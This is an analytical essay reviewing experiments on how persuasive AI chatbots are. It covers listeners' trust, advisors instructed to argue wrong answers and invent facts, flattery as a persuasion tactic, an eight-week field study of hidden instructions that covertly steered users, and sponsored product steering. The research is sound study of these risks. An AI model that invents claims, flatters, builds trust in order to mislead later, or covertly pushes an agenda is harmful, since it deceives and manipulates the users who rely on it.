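The number of claims is not a sign of a strong case if the sender can always produce more. Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims whichever side it argues. If its side is right, eight of the claims are true and it invents two. If its side is wrong, four are true and it invents six. A Bayesian listener who knows this, starts at 50% confidence that the chatbot's side is right, and can't check any claims would stay at 50%, because she hears ten claims either way. If she checked one claim at random and found it true, her confidence should rise to 67%, since that result is twice as likely when the chatbot's side is right. Only claims she can verify or judge from her own knowledge should change her belief. Correlation neglect would further mislead a listener who counts claims if some of them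 repeated the same fact.

People in the expert comparison do not seem to have successfully checked many claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had made things up (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the total number of claims explained 89%.

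This is good evidence that listeners couldn't screen out false claims, but it doesn't prove that they updated badly. A Bayesian who can't tell true claims from false ones also has to treat them alike. She protects herself by discounting all of them according to how often the sender makes things up, and the experiment didn't measure how much people discounted.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A rapid stream of claims can blur this distinction even if the sender does not intend to deceive. The typical conversation in the policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims, including time to read and reply.

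People may also be less critical when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a model argued against people's opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were chatting with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were chatting with a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. The same model wrote the replies for both groups, so better information can't explain the difference. This effect can't account for AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody in the experiment with the debaters was told which partner was an AI, but it could add to a chatbot's influence where its identity is clear.

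The existing data cannot settle the question using the test based on average movement. In the expert comparison, the debaters chose which side to argue, so the facts may have favored the assigned positions. In November, Chen and colleagues had models argue both sides, and people moved toward the model's side whichever one it argued. But each person heard the side they had opposed, and good information would bring people with opposing views closer together even if they made no mistakes in reasoning.

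AI is therefore more persuasive than skilled people mostly because it produces information faster. Listeners probably both learn from that information and make too little allowance for the fact that AI can argue either side at length. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to their response.

An experimenter could measure the effect of extra claims by repeating Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment and randomly assigning the model to make 12 or 37 claims. If the extra claims moved people as far toward wrong answers as toward right ones, the gain in persuasion would come from the number of claims alone.

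## Do the effects survive repeated contact and ordinary use?

Most experiments so far have paid people for a single session with an unfamiliar persuader. Ordinary users return to the same chatbot for months and choose the topics themselves. Familiarity could make them more trusting or more wary, and the subject a chatbot is meant to persuade them about may never come up.

### How a Bayesian learns whom to trust

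Suppose a user asks a chatbot yes-or-no questions on which she has no opinion. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the chatbot is reliable, meaning right nine times out of ten, and a 10% chance that it is misleading, meaning wrong nine times out of ten. If she learns the right answer after each question, one error lowers her estimate that it is reliable from 90% to 50%. A second error lowers it to 10%, and she should then choose the opposite of whatever answer the chatbot gives.

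If nobody tells her the answers, her estimate stays at 90% however many questions she asks, because either kind of chatbot would say yes about half the time. Her own knowledge can partly replace feedback. If she is 80% sure of an answer and the chatbot disagrees, her estimate falls to 76%. But a persuasive chatbot can interfere with this, because when it talks a user out of a right answer, she thinks the mistake was hers.

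### Advisors that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people learn to trust an advisor. In the first three, 671 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to invent information.

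A "helpful" advisor argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, a "mixed" one on two of them, and an "unhelpful" one on none. On the fifth, every advisor argued against the participant's answer. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many participants adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

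| Participant's own answer | Format | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and right | Conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Sure and right | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Sure and right | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

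With feedback, people followed the helpful advisor much more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The hints, which only named an answer, were less persuasive than conversations, but feedback affected them similarly, so people may have learned whether the advisor's answers were reliable without forming a closer bond with it.

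Participants who couldn't tell the advisors apart without feedback were not necessarily making an error, because counting agreements gave them no information about which advisor they had. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that every participant had answered two correctly and every advisor agreed with her on two.

How much participants trusted the advisor is harder to justify. They were nearly certain of their answers to those four questions, and the advisor disputed two of them. A Bayesian who trusted her own certainty would have concluded that the advisor was right about half the time and given its advice no weight. Yet about 89% of people who were unsure of their fifth answer switched to the advisor's. Either its arguments persuaded them, or it had already convinced them that their earlier answers were wrong.

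Feedback gave participants a much clearer reason to keep their fifth answer, because it showed that they had been right each time the unhelpful advisor disagreed with them. But 61% of unsure participants switched, compared with the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues would expect from uncertainty alone. These participants noticed that something was wrong, since they rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

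Feedback can also help a sender who wants to mislead, because the sender could give good advice until people trust it and then mislead them when it matters. When participants were sure and right, the helpful advisor's fifth answer was its first wrong one. Of those who had seen its record, 67% accepted that answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Following it was reasonable, because they had been wrong each time it had disagreed with them before.

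The results seem to conflict with the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people followed Claude less over time even though they weren't told the correct answers until the end. But those people could answer about 70% of the questions without help, so they had more knowledge to check Claude's claims against. They could also get some idea of its reliability from how often they agreed with it.

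Ordinary users often get no clear feedback either. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of dietary or career advice may arrive late and depend on many other things. Users also rarely ask for evidence. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which studied a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of Americans, found that users asked for evidence in 0.22% of conversations about politics and introduced a source of their own in 0.36%. Some may have checked the answers elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

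*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the chatbot's answers could make people more skeptical.

### Trust in models and in people

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online and used either GPT-5 or another participant as the advisor. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five questions, people's final answers matched the one GPT-5 argued for 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the answer a person had already given. When the advisor disagreed on the first question, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human advisor's 50% of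 the time, so GPT-5 was more persuasive even before it had a track record.

On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors succeeded 51% and 45% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that they often couldn't explain an answer well even when it was right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

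Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in models starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up through good advice. The user in the opening example behaves the same way, because someone who starts at 90% has little room to become more trusting. But the evidence that good advice adds nothing is weaker. In one comparison that the researchers had not planned, a helpful record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%.

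People were also poor at judging why an advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the advisor had instructions to mislead them. A Bayesian would ignore an advisor that guesses, but do the opposite of what a consistently deceptive one recommends.

### Truth, flattery and giving in

These experiments provide mixed evidence that right answers are easier to argue for. On the last question of the first experiment, GPT-4.5 succeeded 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. In the fourth experiment, human advisors did clearly better when they argued for the right answer (65%) than for the wrong one (33%). GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing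 for the right answer gave models an advantage of about 1 point with people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points with those who were 90% confident.

Some of the models' truth advantage may have come from GPT-4.5 conceding. It conceded in about one in ten conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, but almost never when it defended a right one. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed some of the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most often. When they excluded the conversations in which a model conceded, the overall truth advantage was no longer statistically significant, though it still grew with people's confidence. Models that follow instructions more strictly may therefore protect people less from false claims.

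A model labeled 14 features in the transcripts, and flattery was the one most consistently associated with success. When the advisor's first message flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds that she ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high as without flattery, after adjusting for how she had opened the conversation. Nobody randomly assigned advisors to flatter, so the flattery may not have caused the agreement. GPT-5 also persuaded most participants even though it flattered them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

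Students who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, while self-rated subject expertise made no clear difference. But *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) links the same trait to greater susceptibility. It also reports that people stayed close to their initial convictions after repeated exposure to a model's arguments.

### Why people argue back less with AI

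A user can test a chatbot by arguing with it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models that had to defend a wrong answer gave in 11.0% of the time when the participant initially disagreed and 2.6% of the time when the participant initially agreed.

Tomaino and S. Jung found that people argue less when they think they are talking to a machine (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026). In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said this was because an AI cannot truly hold an opinion, or because its position is fixed in advance. But a user who doesn't argue loses a chance to find the weak points in the AI's case.

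Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment provides a weak check on this effect. They did not tell participants whether their advisor was a human or an AI, and 53% of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. Human advisors succeeded about equally often with participants who mistook them for AI (51%) and those who recognized them as human (47%). However, the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, and the experiment's questions had right answers, whereas Tomaino's participants discussed matters of opinion.

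### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Five short conversations in one session can't measure effects over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot with common commercial features, such as web search and voice, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began so they would get used to it.

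The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. In the final survey, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

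| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's side | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, toward the chatbot's side | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

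The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth group's 1-point change in support could be due to chance.

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that connects naturally to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered basic income at least once.

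Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), five times the actual figure. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who heard the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations.

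These arguments were brief, and many people had heard them weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the arguments within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on those who heard them was 0.14, compared with 0.087 among people with an opening in the last week. This suggests that the effect fades, but the groups depended on which topics people chose to discuss, so the comparison is not randomized.

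Repetition did not seem to increase persuasion. In the stealth group, the third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up in the effect either. In theory, a sender can gain a lot by repeating a report ten times to someone who treats every copy as new evidence, but this chatbot rarely had the chance to repeat itself even three times in ordinary use.

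A direct conversation can have a more lasting effect. During the first four weeks, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was either favorable toward social media or balanced. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about six times that of the stealth campaign after three weeks.

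People in the stealth group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than people who used the unmodified chatbot did, by 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study, although they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. A company could reach more people by having the chatbot raise its subject more often, but more of them would probably notice.

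A determined company might produce larger effects than this experiment did. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained, while a company could also train the model to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, and ordinary users are not paid to keep talking.

### Where is the influence outside experiments?

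Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in the real world as in experiments, its effects would already be visible. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7% replied. He adds that foreign influence operations using ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience, and that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

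This is good evidence against very large effects, but not against smaller ones. Many other things affect an election, and an advertisement made with AI differs from a conversation. A chatbot could also be highly persuasive without noticeably changing an election result. If the texting campaign had moved everyone who replied by 21 points, as the overt conversation about basic income did, support among all the voters it contacted would have risen by less than 0.4 points. Polls would not detect a shift of that size, though it could decide a very close race.

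Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening, and that changing a settled view is harder still. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign would therefore save only about a quarter to a half, even though the model's text costs almost nothing.

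Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. The covert accounts on Reddit are a partial exception because, as Linch notes, they ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. But people post on r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention as a campaign does.

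Users sometimes raise politics themselves. In the Rutgers panel, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, but more than half concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Nearly half of the Rutgers panel had at least one political conversation during the year. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information. People who ask for this information may be easier to reach than those in the stealth experiment, but Velez and colleagues expect them to be more politically engaged and therefore harder to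 persuade.

### When the user starts the conversation

Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media. Lack of attention is less of an obstacle in shopping and personal advice, because someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy or whether to leave her job has raised the subject herself and wants an answer. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade.

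People often bring personal matters to chatbots. Health was the most common main subject in the Rutgers panel, at about 10% of conversations. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that people increasingly ask models to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. It also analyzed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware that they used models this way and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the results.

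People get only partial feedback in these areas. A buyer finds out whether she likes the book she chose, but not whether she would have preferred the one the chatbot criticized. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice never sees how staying would have turned out. Either person could remain satisfied with a chatbot that regularly steers them toward worse choices.

The evidence that chatbots can steer shoppers comes from recruited participants who used an unfamiliar chatbot once. Regular customers might become wary of an assistant that keeps recommending sponsored products. They might also become less willing to keep using it, as people in the stealth group did on average. A shop could measure this by having its assistant favor a random set of products for some customers over several months, then comparing their returns, repeat purchases and continued use with those of other customers.
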